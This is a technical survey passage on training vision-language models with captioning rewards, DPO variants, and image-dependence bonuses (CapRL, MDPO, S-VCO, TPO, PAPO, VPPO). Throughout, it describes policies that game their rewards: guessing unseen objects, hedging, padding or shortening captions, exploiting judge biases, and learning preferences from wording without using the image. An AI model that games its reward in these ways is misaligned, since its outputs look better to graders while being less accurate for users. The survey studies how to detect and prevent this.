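However, F1 can reward guessing. Adding an object raises the expected score whenever its chance of being present exceeds half the current score. That threshold is 37% for the longer description and 20% for the shorter one. A policy that has learned what kitchens usually contain could earn reward by listing forks and chairs it hasn't detected in the image.

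Nguyen and colleagues found that 93.2% of mentions were correct, so the captions were not full of wrong guesses. They included a KL penalty, partly to stop the captions from turning into bare lists of objects. But they used COCO's object annotations for both the reward and the evaluation, and trained each model only once. The score also ignores colours and relations, so a caption can get these wrong without lowering its score.

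A list of objects leaves out much of what a long description contains. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) instead gives a judge, Gemini 3 Pro, the image, the policy's description and a reference description. The judge lists the differences between the two descriptions and checks each against the image, so it can mark an error in either or both. One version of the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_{\text{policy}} - E_{\text{ref}}}{2\,W D}$$

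where $D$ is the number of differences, each $E$ is a weighted count of errors, and $W$ is the largest weight. A false claim has the highest weight, an omission a lower one, and a fault of style the lowest. If the policy's description and the reference make equally serious errors, the reward is 0.5.

Changing the weights moves the policy along the trade-off. The results are averages per description on 160 images.

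| Weights for style, omission and falsehood | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

From the first row to the last, false claims fall by 0.86 and missing facts rise by 0.43, so there are two fewer false claims for each additional missing fact. A developer can use this ratio to decide whether to continue.

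When the judge gave each description a single overall score from 0 to 10, the policy quickly learned to write much shorter descriptions, which made fewer false claims but left out more facts. The developers had mentioned coverage in the judge's instructions but also told the judge to penalise hallucination more than omission, so they had asked for some of this caution without specifying how much.

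When the reward is based on comparing claims, a policy can avoid clear errors by hedging, for example by writing that the cup is "possibly red". *ClaimDiff-RL* counts hedges from a list of such phrases, allows one per 90 words, and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each additional one. A description with no detected differences gets a neutral reward, because a full reward would favour short and vague text. According to the paper, a policy might still repeat safe details or find hedges that are not on the list.

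Omissions are also harder to judge than false claims. Gemini counted an average of 0.80 missing facts per description when it had a human-written reference, and 0.44 without one. Its counts correlated with those of GPT-5.2 at 0.54 for false claims, but only 0.33 for missing facts. A reward for coverage is therefore likely to be noisier than a penalty for errors.

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) uses a checklist of facts. One part of its reward gives 1 point for each item the caption supports and subtracts 0.5 for each item it contradicts. If a guess about an item can only be right or wrong, it raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

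### Testing whether a description is useful

Another approach is to reward a description for how much someone could learn from it without seeing the image. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the description to a text-only language model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the image. The share of correct answers is the reward. To make sure the questions require the image, the researchers keep only those that a small vision-language model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

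For comparison, they also trained policies on scores from models that judge captions directly, and these scores favoured particular lengths. One model gave short captions higher scores, and the policy trained on it eventually wrote only ":description". Another gave long captions higher scores, and its policy added passages unrelated to the image.

The question-based reward worked much better. Answers based only on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions were correct 39.9% of the time before training and 48.3% after, matching the accuracy with captions from the 72-billion-parameter version. However, this evaluation closely resembles the reward.

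This reward does not penalize a false statement if no question depends on it. Even when a question does, guessing can raise the expected reward. Suppose a description omits the colour of a cup, and the text-only model guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time. If the policy writes "red" and is right 40% of the time, its expected reward rises, even though the statement is false 60% of the time.

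When Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained with a question-based reward alone in *CCCaption*, the captions became less correct late in training, as expected, while the reward kept rising. They then added a second reward, for which a judge checks up to five statements from each caption against the image. The results below are for OCRBench, whose images contain text.

| Reward | Questions answered correctly from the caption | Correctness of the caption |
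|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Questions only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

The correctness reward alone made the captions more accurate but much less useful, as one would expect from a policy that avoids details it might get wrong. The question reward alone did not improve even the score it was meant to raise. On a set of charts, however, each reward alone slightly improved both measures, so the conflict between accuracy and usefulness depends on the images.

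### Limits on length

A minimum length seems a simple way to stop a policy from saying too little. An upper limit, or a penalty on long answers like the one in LLaVA-RLHF, does not prevent this.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *BalCapRL*. Their reward has separate parts for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption, and good writing. The writing part drops to zero if the caption's length relative to the reference falls outside a set range. DCScore measures correctness and completeness together, while in CapArena a judge compares whole captions. Higher scores are better on both.

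| Permitted length relative to the reference | Average tokens | DCScore | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 131 | 43.3 | −34.0 |
| No limit | 81 | 39.0 | −32.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 80 | 39.4 | −31.0 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 203 | 52.0 | −19.0 |
| 0.5 to 4 times | 322 | 55.4 | −54.0 |

Without a lower limit on length, the captions became shorter even though the reward included coverage. In a separate experiment with the length range in place, removing the coverage part lowered DCScore only from 52.0 to 51.8. In this setup, the lower limit seems to have been the main thing that kept the model from saying less.

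A minimum length can encourage padding, and a generous maximum leaves room for it. With the widest range in the table, captions became more complete but did much worse in direct comparisons. CapRL's captions show a similar pattern. They were much better for answering questions, but Ye and colleagues found that they averaged 403 tokens and scored −50.6 on CapArena, below the untrained model.

Padding can also hide errors, as subjective remarks did with Gunjal and colleagues' classifier. Ye and colleagues therefore give credit only for statements about something a person could point to in the image. Without this rule, the policy filled its description of three stone blocks with remarks about their "balance and harmony", and DCScore fell to 39.2, below the untrained model's score. A drawback is that the rule gives no direct credit for reasonable inferences, such as that a dog with a dripping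 coat has been swimming.

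## Preferences learned without looking at the image

A policy can also lower its training loss without using the image. The DPO loss falls whenever preferred responses become more likely relative to rejected ones. If the preferred responses in a dataset share a style, the policy can distinguish them from the rejected ones by their wording, even if every label is correct.

### How wording can separate the pairs

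Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference for one response over another into a text part and an image part:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{image}}$$

The model's preference for one response over another is the sum of a text part, which it would have without the image, and an image part, which the image adds. DPO increases the sum, so training can succeed by increasing the text part alone.

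Suppose every rejected description in a dataset is a correct one with a false detail added to the end, such as "with a tennis ball between its paws" after a description of a dog. A policy that learns to avoid such endings will favour the correct description, but it will also avoid "with a cushion in the background" when there is a cushion in the image. If avoiding these endings widens the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss from 0 to 20, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, whatever the image shows.

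Style can also account for part of a measured improvement. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) used DPO to improve how Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, answers questions about photographs. Their score counts how many things from human captions an answer correctly mentions. They attributed 42% of the improvement in this score to longer answers.

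### Training with the images removed

In the MDPO paper, Wang and colleagues tested how much DPO relies on images. They trained Bunny-3B on 10,000 preference pairs from VL-Feedback, the dataset that GPT-4V ranked, once with the images and once without them. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, where both received images. The researchers called the problem unconditional preference because the learned preference does not depend on the image. The paper on PerPO, a later training method, calls it image-unconditional reward hacking.

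MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so this test could have missed a small benefit from the images. But Feng and colleagues found signs of the same problem in another model, LLaVA. They compared its internal representations of 200 images, some intact and some with important content removed. The representations of the two groups largely overlapped, before and after DPO.

*Context Blindness in DPO* reports a similar result for text. It measures how much a model's preference for the correct response grows when the prompt includes a helpful caption. After training with DPO or either of two variants, the caption made almost no difference to this preference for most pairs. This is weaker evidence about images, because the model had the image either way and the caption may have added little information.

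### Reward models that hardly need the image

Reward models learn from the same kind of pairs, with a loss of the same form. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B on three datasets, VL-Feedback, RLHF-V and POVID. The rejected responses in POVID are correct answers with errors inserted. They removed the images during training, testing or both, and measured how often the reward model scored the preferred response higher. The test pairs were new but came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

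| Training input | Test input | VL-Feedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Image and text | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Text only | Image and text | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Image and text | Text only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A model that never received an image could thus identify the preferred response in 85.4% of the VL-Feedback pairs. This probably explains much of the MDPO result, since Bunny's training pairs came from that dataset. The last row shows that reward models trained with images hardly needed them either.

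Using the text isn't always a mistake, because a clear and complete answer may be better than a rambling one whatever the image shows. But such a preference should carry over to other datasets, and much of what these models learned did not. Their average accuracy fell from 91.4% on the dataset each was trained on to 68.1% on the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own dataset and as little as 47.8% on another.

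The datasets also differ in their images and in how their makers chose the preferred responses, so Li and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of text shortcuts. They divided the pairs from the other datasets by whether a text-only reward model ranked them correctly. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model misranked than on those it ranked correctly. Such a large gap suggests that both models relied on many of the same cues, though some of the misranked pairs may be hard or mislabelled.

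Length is one such cue. The preferred response is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a length rule learned from one dataset would often fail on the other. However, text-only accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths in the test sets. In POVID, the inserted errors often came with descriptive details the question had not asked for, and the reward models learned to give such details a low score. When Li and colleagues slightly changed the two responses in one pair, both the ordinary and the text-only model scored the wrong one higher.

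Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and gives each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{main}} + L_{\text{text}}}$$

where each $L$ is that model's loss on the pair. Suppose the main model's loss is 0.31. If the text-only model ranks the pair correctly with a loss of 0.05, the weight is 0.14. If it ranks the pair wrongly with a loss of 1.31, the weight is 0.81. Training therefore concentrates on pairs for which the text is misleading or insufficient. After training, the text-only model is no longer needed.

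Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 answers by InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers.

| Benchmark and reward model's training data | No selection | Ordinary reward model | Reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet (general ability), RLHF-V | 43.4 | 39.9 | 44.5 |
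| LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V | 73.3 | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench, POVID | 73.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 |

In these three cases, selecting answers with the ordinary reward model gave worse results than no selection. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, since choosing the answers with the highest reward lowered quality. In the other six combinations of dataset and benchmark, the ordinary model improved on no selection. The reweighted model did better than the ordinary one in all nine, though sometimes only slightly.

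A judge can also base its choice on the order of the responses. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the correct choices were balanced. Rewarding the judge for consistent verdicts when the image inputs were swapped largely removed this bias.

### Comparing images instead of responses

MDPO keeps the DPO loss and adds two more. One compares the same response under two images:

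$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I',x)}\right)$$

where $I'$ is a degraded copy of the image. Since the response is the same on both sides, its wording can't separate them. If training makes the response twice as likely with either image, the change cancels and the loss stays at 0.69. It falls only if the response gains more with the intact image than with the degraded one. Later methods use a similar comparison, with masked images, as a reward in reinforcement learning.

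The other loss is an anchor for the preferred response, whose probability often falls during ordinary DPO. In its simplest form, it is

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)}\right)$$

This loss doesn't involve the rejected response, so making that response less likely can't reduce it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.73 if the preferred response becomes half as likely, and falls to 0.66 if that response becomes twice as likely.

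Bunny-3B scored 2.28 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench with ordinary DPO and 2.96 with MDPO. Human judges rated the MDPO model's answers as good as or better than the DPO model's on 89% of the questions, but that figure doesn't separate wins from ties. MDPO also lowered Bunny's coverage, so part of its improvement on descriptions came from saying less.

The improvement was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report MMHal-Bench scores of 2.16 before training, 2.06 after DPO and 2.39 after MDPO, using the same kind of data.

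MDPO creates its degraded images by "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the original, but the paper doesn't specify whether the crop keeps or removes that share. A table caption refers to insufficient visual information, which suggests that the crop keeps it. If the crop removed it instead, the dog, sofa and cup would usually still be visible, and the loss would lower the relative probability of a description that was still correct.

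Comparing two images also breaks a step in the derivation of DPO, because the term in the reward formula that doesn't depend on the response cancels only if both sides have the same image. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. With one set of images, training on image comparisons gave an average score 1.97 points lower than ordinary DPO, and with another set it was 0.56 points lower. Image comparisons may also teach the model less than response comparisons do, so the uncancelled term may not explain the whole difference.

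Their method, IC-VCO, avoids the problem by putting both images in one prompt and telling the model which one to describe. The two responses then have the same input, so the term cancels again.

*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the preferred response with the model's own answer to the same prompt without the image. This targets guesses based on language habits, though some of those guesses are correct. Answers written without an image may also have a recognisable style, and the policy could then tell them from the preferred responses by wording.

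### Can a model reject a crop without reading it?

A model gains nothing in MDPO's image comparison by recognising a style of writing, but it may learn a visual shortcut instead. Wu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to reject images that look cropped or noisy without checking whether their details match the text. For example, it could make every detailed response less likely whenever an image looks damaged. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the intact image.

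*Context Blindness in DPO* includes a safeguard against a similar problem. Its method, C²-DPO, trains the model to prefer the correct response more strongly when the prompt includes a caption than when it doesn't. It also applies ordinary DPO to the prompt without the caption, so the model can't widen the difference just by getting worse when the caption is missing.

No one appears to have tested directly whether models trained with MDPO use the cropping shortcut. One could crop the photograph of the dog so that the cup remains fully visible, then ask what colour the cup is. If MDPO training made the model less likely to answer "red" for this crop, that would suggest the model was reacting to the cropping itself.

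The available evidence is indirect and comes from comparing different kinds of degraded images. Feng and colleagues made 30 versions of each image, each with a random 9% hidden, and kept the version least similar to the original as measured by CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Using LLaVA-1.5-7B, they compared this method with simpler ways to degrade an image.

| Degraded image | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER, responses with a hallucination |
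|---|---|---|
| Mask chosen with CLIP | 3.03 | 10.3% |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 12.3% |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 11.3% |
| 30% of blocks hidden at random | 2.64 | 14.1% |
| Rotated | 2.47 | 12.5% |

The chosen mask did best on both measures, which fits the idea that a useful comparison requires the model to notice missing content. However, black images did better than crops on MMHal-Bench, even though they are probably the easiest to recognise without reading anything.

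Other comparisons are also mixed. In *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write alternative text for images, black images gave a word-overlap score of 14.29, compared with 14.48 for noisy images and 14.18 for crops. *CV-OPD* (2026) uses an altered image in a different training method, in which a model learns from a teacher's output. Black images gave 76.76% accuracy, no better than the 76.81% without an altered-image comparison, while random crops gave 77.20%.

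Wang and colleagues also tried an unrelated photograph as the degraded image. Such a photograph has no signs of cropping, but a model can reject it based on its subject alone. Trained this way, Bunny scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench, and 40.7% of its descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object, about the same as the 40.3% without the image comparison.

A model could learn little from easy comparisons even if it used no shortcut, because the loss gives little weight to pairs the model already separates well.

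### Images that differ in one detail

A counterfactual pair consists of two images that differ in a meaningful detail, each with a response that is true of that image and false of the other. For the photograph of the dog, the second image might show a blue cup, with "The cup is blue" as its response. Wu and colleagues assembled more than 11,000 such pairs. The images in a pair differ in which object is present, an attribute such as colour, the number of objects, or their left–right position. Software generated or edited the images for all but the position changes, so the altered images may show traces of editing.

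To keep a model from exploiting such traces, their method, S-VCO, uses each image as the correct one in turn. In simplified form, with $h(I,y)$ standing for $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(h(I,y) - h(I',y)\big) - \log \sigma\big(h(I',y') - h(I,y')\big)$$

where $y$ is true of the original image $I$, and $y'$ of the edited image $I'$. The full version compares each image with having no image, instead of comparing the two directly.

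Suppose a policy learns only to recognise edited images and lowers $h$ by 1 for any response to them. The first term falls to 0.31, but the second rises to 1.31, so their sum rises from 1.39 to 1.63. This shortcut therefore increases the loss, but would have reduced it without the second term.

The table shows the average improvement over the untrained model across all the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used.

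| Method | Training data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | VL-Feedback | 0.8% | −0.1% |
| MDPO | VL-Feedback | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| DPO | Counterfactual pairs | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| MDPO | Counterfactual pairs | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| S-VCO | Counterfactual pairs | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| S-VCO, one direction only | Counterfactual pairs | not tested | 6.0% |

Using both directions helped, as one would expect if it blocks a shortcut, but the one-directional version also has only half as many comparisons to learn from. Ordinary DPO improved considerably with the counterfactual pairs, although these differ from VL-Feedback in their questions and responses as well as their images. MDPO improved with them on one model but not on the other, so replacing the images doesn't reliably help a method that always favours the original image.

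Deng and colleagues compared two sets of altered images. One came from a text-to-image model, which creates a new scene and so also changes the background and style. For the other, they used an image editor to change only one detail. The edited images were much more similar to the originals, with a CLIP similarity score of 94.7, compared with 72.9 for the generated images.

Five existing methods, including DPO and MDPO, all did slightly better with the edited images. Their average scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.08 to 0.61 points for one base model and by 0.25 to 1.23 for another. IC-VCO gained 0.52 and 0.56 points. During training, the models ranked fewer of the edited pairs correctly. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the edited pairs require attention to detail, though smaller differences would be harder to learn even if the models had never used a shortcut on the generated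 images.

Only 828 of the 19,453 edited samples concern relations between objects. After training on the full set with IC-VCO, LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B improved from 89.0 to 92.7 on AMBER's questions about whether objects are present, but fell from 74.5 to 70.5 on its questions about relations. Deng and colleagues suggest that the shortage of relation examples may be partly responsible. The shortage can't be the only cause, because training with S-VCO on the same edited images raised the relation score to 79.2.

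*Learning More from Less* (2026) applies counterfactual pairs to charts. It combines ordinary DPO on the answers with a loss that makes the correct answer more likely for the original chart than for an altered one. This loss compares the images in only one direction, so it lacks the symmetry that penalises a policy for merely recognising altered images.

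## Rewarding the model for depending on the image

In GRPO, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model got it from the image or worked it out from the question alone. Researchers have tested how much the images contribute to this training by removing them.

### Training on the wrong images

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems, each with a diagram. In one run they blanked every diagram, and in another they gave each problem a random diagram from the dataset. In a third they kept the diagrams but removed the question and its conditions from the text. The table shows each model's average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks with intact problems.

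| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| GRPO, intact problems | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| GRPO, blank diagrams | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| GRPO, random diagrams | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training with blank diagrams produced half of the usual gain for the smaller model and 86% of it for the larger one. This is possible because a model can sometimes solve a problem from the text alone or guess the answer correctly. The 7B model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank diagrams before training on them and 14.1% afterward. Any sound reasoning that led to those answers also helps when there is a diagram.

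Despite this result, the 7B model trained with GRPO on intact problems still used the images. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the benchmark images with blank ones, its accuracy fell from 53.5% to 30.7%, a slightly larger drop than the untrained model's. But most of what it gained from training was probably better reasoning about text. On one benchmark, ordinary GRPO added 5.0 points on problems whose text contained most of the information and only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two most visual kinds.

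Some evidence from medicine suggests that training weakens models' use of images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two published versions that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and one on questions with images. Each model answered 400 questions with the right image, with a grey rectangle, and with another image chosen at random from the same benchmark.

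| Measure | Original model | Trained on text | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right image | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, grey rectangle | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy, wrong image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Answers that differ between right and wrong image | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |

Training with images raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the model was tested with the right image and by 5 points when it was tested with the wrong one. The trained model also changed its answer on 34 fewer of the 400 questions when the image changed.

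Zafar and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the model didn't use the image at all for the other 60.2% of its answers, because a question like "Is the liver normal?" can have the same correct answer for two patients. Their measures also give conflicting results on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, where the share of changed answers fell from 43% to 29% but the accuracy advantage of the right image over a wrong one grew from 9 to 17 percentage points. Each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, so such differences are uncertain. On pathology images, the text-trained model scored higher with wrong images (65%) than with right ones (56%), but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

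### Token rewards from a noisy image

If a reward for answers doesn't teach a model to look, one can try rewarding the looking. The usual signal is the change in a token's probability when something corrupts the image. MDPO makes this comparison for whole responses, and Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, make it for each token. Their method, TPO, adds noise to the image and computes

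$$s_t = z(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t}) - z(y_t \mid I',x,y_{<t})$$

where $I'$ is the noisy image and $z$ is the token's logit, the raw score that a model computes before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The token's reward is then

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the preferred response} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the rejected response} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 1 when the noise makes no difference and always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. TPO adds $\log(c_t / c_t^{\text{ref}})$ to each token's part of the DPO log-ratio, where $c_t$ is the reward and $c_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the same reward under the reference model. A higher $s_t$ lowers the loss in both the preferred and the rejected response. If a rejected description mentions a tennis ball that isn't in the image, the DPO term makes "tennis ball" less likely, while the added term makes those words depend more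 on the image.

Gu and colleagues used the RLHF-V preference pairs without the marks that show where the errors are.

| Model and measure | Untrained | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers with a hallucination, MMHal-Bench | 61.5% | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on edited images, HallusionBench | 41.2% | 37.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, answers with a hallucination, MMHal-Bench | 29.0% | 28.1% | 18.8% |
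| Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on yes-or-no questions, AMBER | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.4% |

The second row is the most relevant, because the edited images contradict what a model would predict from general knowledge. When the researchers reversed the direction of the token rewards, LLaVA hallucinated in 64.6% of its MMHal-Bench answers, more than before training.

It is less clear that the score measures how much a token depends on the image, because TPO still did better than DPO with no added noise. The two copies of the image then differed only by the small loss from converting one of them to numbers and back, which should leave everything in the image recognisable.

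Training also raised the scores of words that hardly need an image. In LLaVA's own answers, the average score of nouns and adjectives rose from 1.48 to 5.67, and that of all other words from 0.83 to 4.59. This may be because $s_t$ is computed from logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model can raise $s_t$ for every token by raising all its logits whenever the image is clean. For two 60-token responses with $\beta$ at 0.1, raising every score from 1 to 5 this way reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.03 without changing the text the model writes. The better benchmark results show that TPO did more than this, but the shortcut could account for part of the rise in scores. Computing $s_t$ from log-probabilities would remove the shortcut.

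### PAPO: a bonus for missing the image

Wang and colleagues, who had traced most of a GRPO-trained model's errors to perception, built a similar comparison into GRPO. Their method, PAPO, maximises

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mask}}) - \eta_1 H(\pi) - \eta_2 H(\pi_{\text{mask}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ is the same model given a masked copy of the image, in which each small square patch has a 60% chance of being black. $D$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original and masked images, and $\gamma$ is its weight. The two entropy terms are a safeguard needed in some runs. The new term rewards divergence between these predictions, while $J_{\text{GRPO}}$ still includes the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The divergence reward requires no labels and applies to every token of every response, right or wrong.

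The paper estimates the divergence as

$$r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi(y \mid I_{\text{mask}},x)}$$

Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 with the photograph of the cup and 0.2 with the masked copy. Then $r$ is 3 and the term is 3 − 1.10 − 1 = 0.90. If the model became certain of the colour in the full photograph, the 0.6 would rise to 1 and the term to 2.39. If it instead lowered the probability for the masked copy from 0.2 to 0.006, $r$ would be 100 and the term about 94. The policy can therefore gain far more by making its masked prediction worse than by improving its prediction from the full photograph, even though enough of the cup may remain visible in the masked copy for "red" to be a sensible answer.

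The formula also exaggerates this incentive. For text sampled from $\pi$, the version whose average is the KL divergence has $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ in the numerator of the ratio. That version rises only from 0.43 to 3.6 in the same example. If the training code follows the printed formula, a few tokens with extreme ratios could dominate the bonus.

### How large are the gains?

The researchers trained on 39,000 questions and tested on nine sets, which were mostly mathematics but also covered counting and logic. Some of their runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the reference penalty and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

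| Baseline | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| GRPO without the reference penalty, 3B | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| GRPO without the reference penalty, 7B | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| DAPO, 3B | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| DAPO, 7B | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty, 7B | 62.3% | 63.2% |

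PAPO's 8.2-point improvement over DAPO is misleading, because the DAPO baseline collapsed during training. Adding an entropy penalty to DAPO delayed the collapse, and PAPO's advantage over this stronger baseline is 0.9 points. Similarly, dropping the reference penalty from GRPO brought the 7B model to 61.3%, and PAPO then added only 0.2 points. The 3B model's gains shrink less against stronger baselines.

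About 61% of the 7B model's total gain over GRPO across the nine test sets came from one test, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The average gain on the other eight was 1.3 points. Counting depends on the image, so this result fits the purpose of the method, but DAPO reached 90.1% on the same test without PAPO.

Wang and colleagues repeated their manual count of errors and found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO. Of 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misperceived the image, PAPO answered 41% correctly, made another perception error on 24%, and made a different kind of error on 25%. Rewarding dependence on the image didn't make the model rely on irrelevant images. The 7B model scored 50.6% on text-only questions with images of pure noise attached, compared with 50.8% for GRPO.

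### The collapse

The bonus helps only within a narrow range of weights. For the 3B model, average accuracy rose from 47.92% with GRPO to 48.55%, 49.26% and 49.92% with $\gamma$ at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, then fell to 34.38% at 0.04. Without entropy terms, the 7B model collapsed at 0.02. Blacking out the whole image made models collapse sooner, possibly because the model can then earn the bonus by reacting to any picture, whatever it contains.

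A collapsed model's answers often begin on topic and then fill with unrelated words and numbers. When GPT-4.1-mini judged only whether each response addressed its question, it scored the collapsed 7B model about 18% lower than the GRPO model. During training, the reward for correct answers falls, and the model's entropy rises with both the intact and the masked image. A growing share of tokens also reaches the clipping limit, which Wang and colleagues describe as an early sign of collapse.

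They tried four ways to stabilise the 7B model at a weight of 0.02.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy | 60.42% |
| Entropy penalty with the intact image | 61.12% |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image | Collapse delayed but not prevented |
| Entropy penalty with both images | 61.66% |
| For comparison, GRPO without the bonus | 58.78% |

The double penalty did not prevent collapse with $\gamma$ at 0.04, or at 0.02 without the reference penalty. A collapse can also be hard to spot in an average score. One run with a weak double penalty collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.35%, above GRPO, because it scored 92.5% on counting. On the other eight sets it was 1.7 points worse than GRPO.

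### Exploitation or instability?

Wang and colleagues report in their main text that the divergence drops sharply during the collapse, along with the reward for correct answers. This suggests unstable training, although they call the collapse "hacking" of the divergence term.

The paper's other evidence suggests that the divergence rose instead. The caption of the plot showing this drop refers to the "loss". Training maximises the divergence, so if the plotted loss is the divergence with a minus sign, a falling curve means that the divergence was rising. The researchers also found that the divergence varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token in the collapsed model as in the GRPO model, which they take as a sign that the collapsed model had learned to earn the bonus with unpredictable text. That is plausible, because the ratio between two predictions is near 1 when both give the next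 word a high probability, while unlikely words allow extreme ratios. But the greater variation doesn't show that the divergence was higher on average.

The bonus clearly contributes to the collapse, since a higher weight triggers it. It isn't the only possible cause, because the 7B model also collapsed under plain DAPO. So the paper shows that the term can destabilise training, but not that the policy collapsed because collapsing earned more reward. A plot of the average divergence through the collapse, with its sign stated, would show whether it did.

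### Using dependence to direct credit

A safer use of the signal is to select which tokens are trained on the answer's reward, without rewarding dependence itself. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) do this with VPPO, a method introduced in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*. For each token, VPPO computes the divergence between the model's predictions with the intact image and with a masked one. Only the 40% of tokens with the highest divergence in each response are used in the update. VPPO also multiplies each response's advantage by a factor of at least 0.9 that increases with the response's average divergence.

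The right answer about the red cup also mentioned a tennis ball. If the ball came from a language habit, masking the image would barely change the probability of "ball", so the filter would probably drop that word. The reward for the correct colour would then no longer make the invented ball more likely, and the penalty for a wrong answer wouldn't make it less likely. Oddly, the factor for whole responses penalises a wrong answer more if it depended heavily on the image than if it was a blind guess.

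| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DAPO with a small entropy penalty | 55.0% |
| The same, on a random 40% of tokens | 54.8% |
| The same, on the 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7% |
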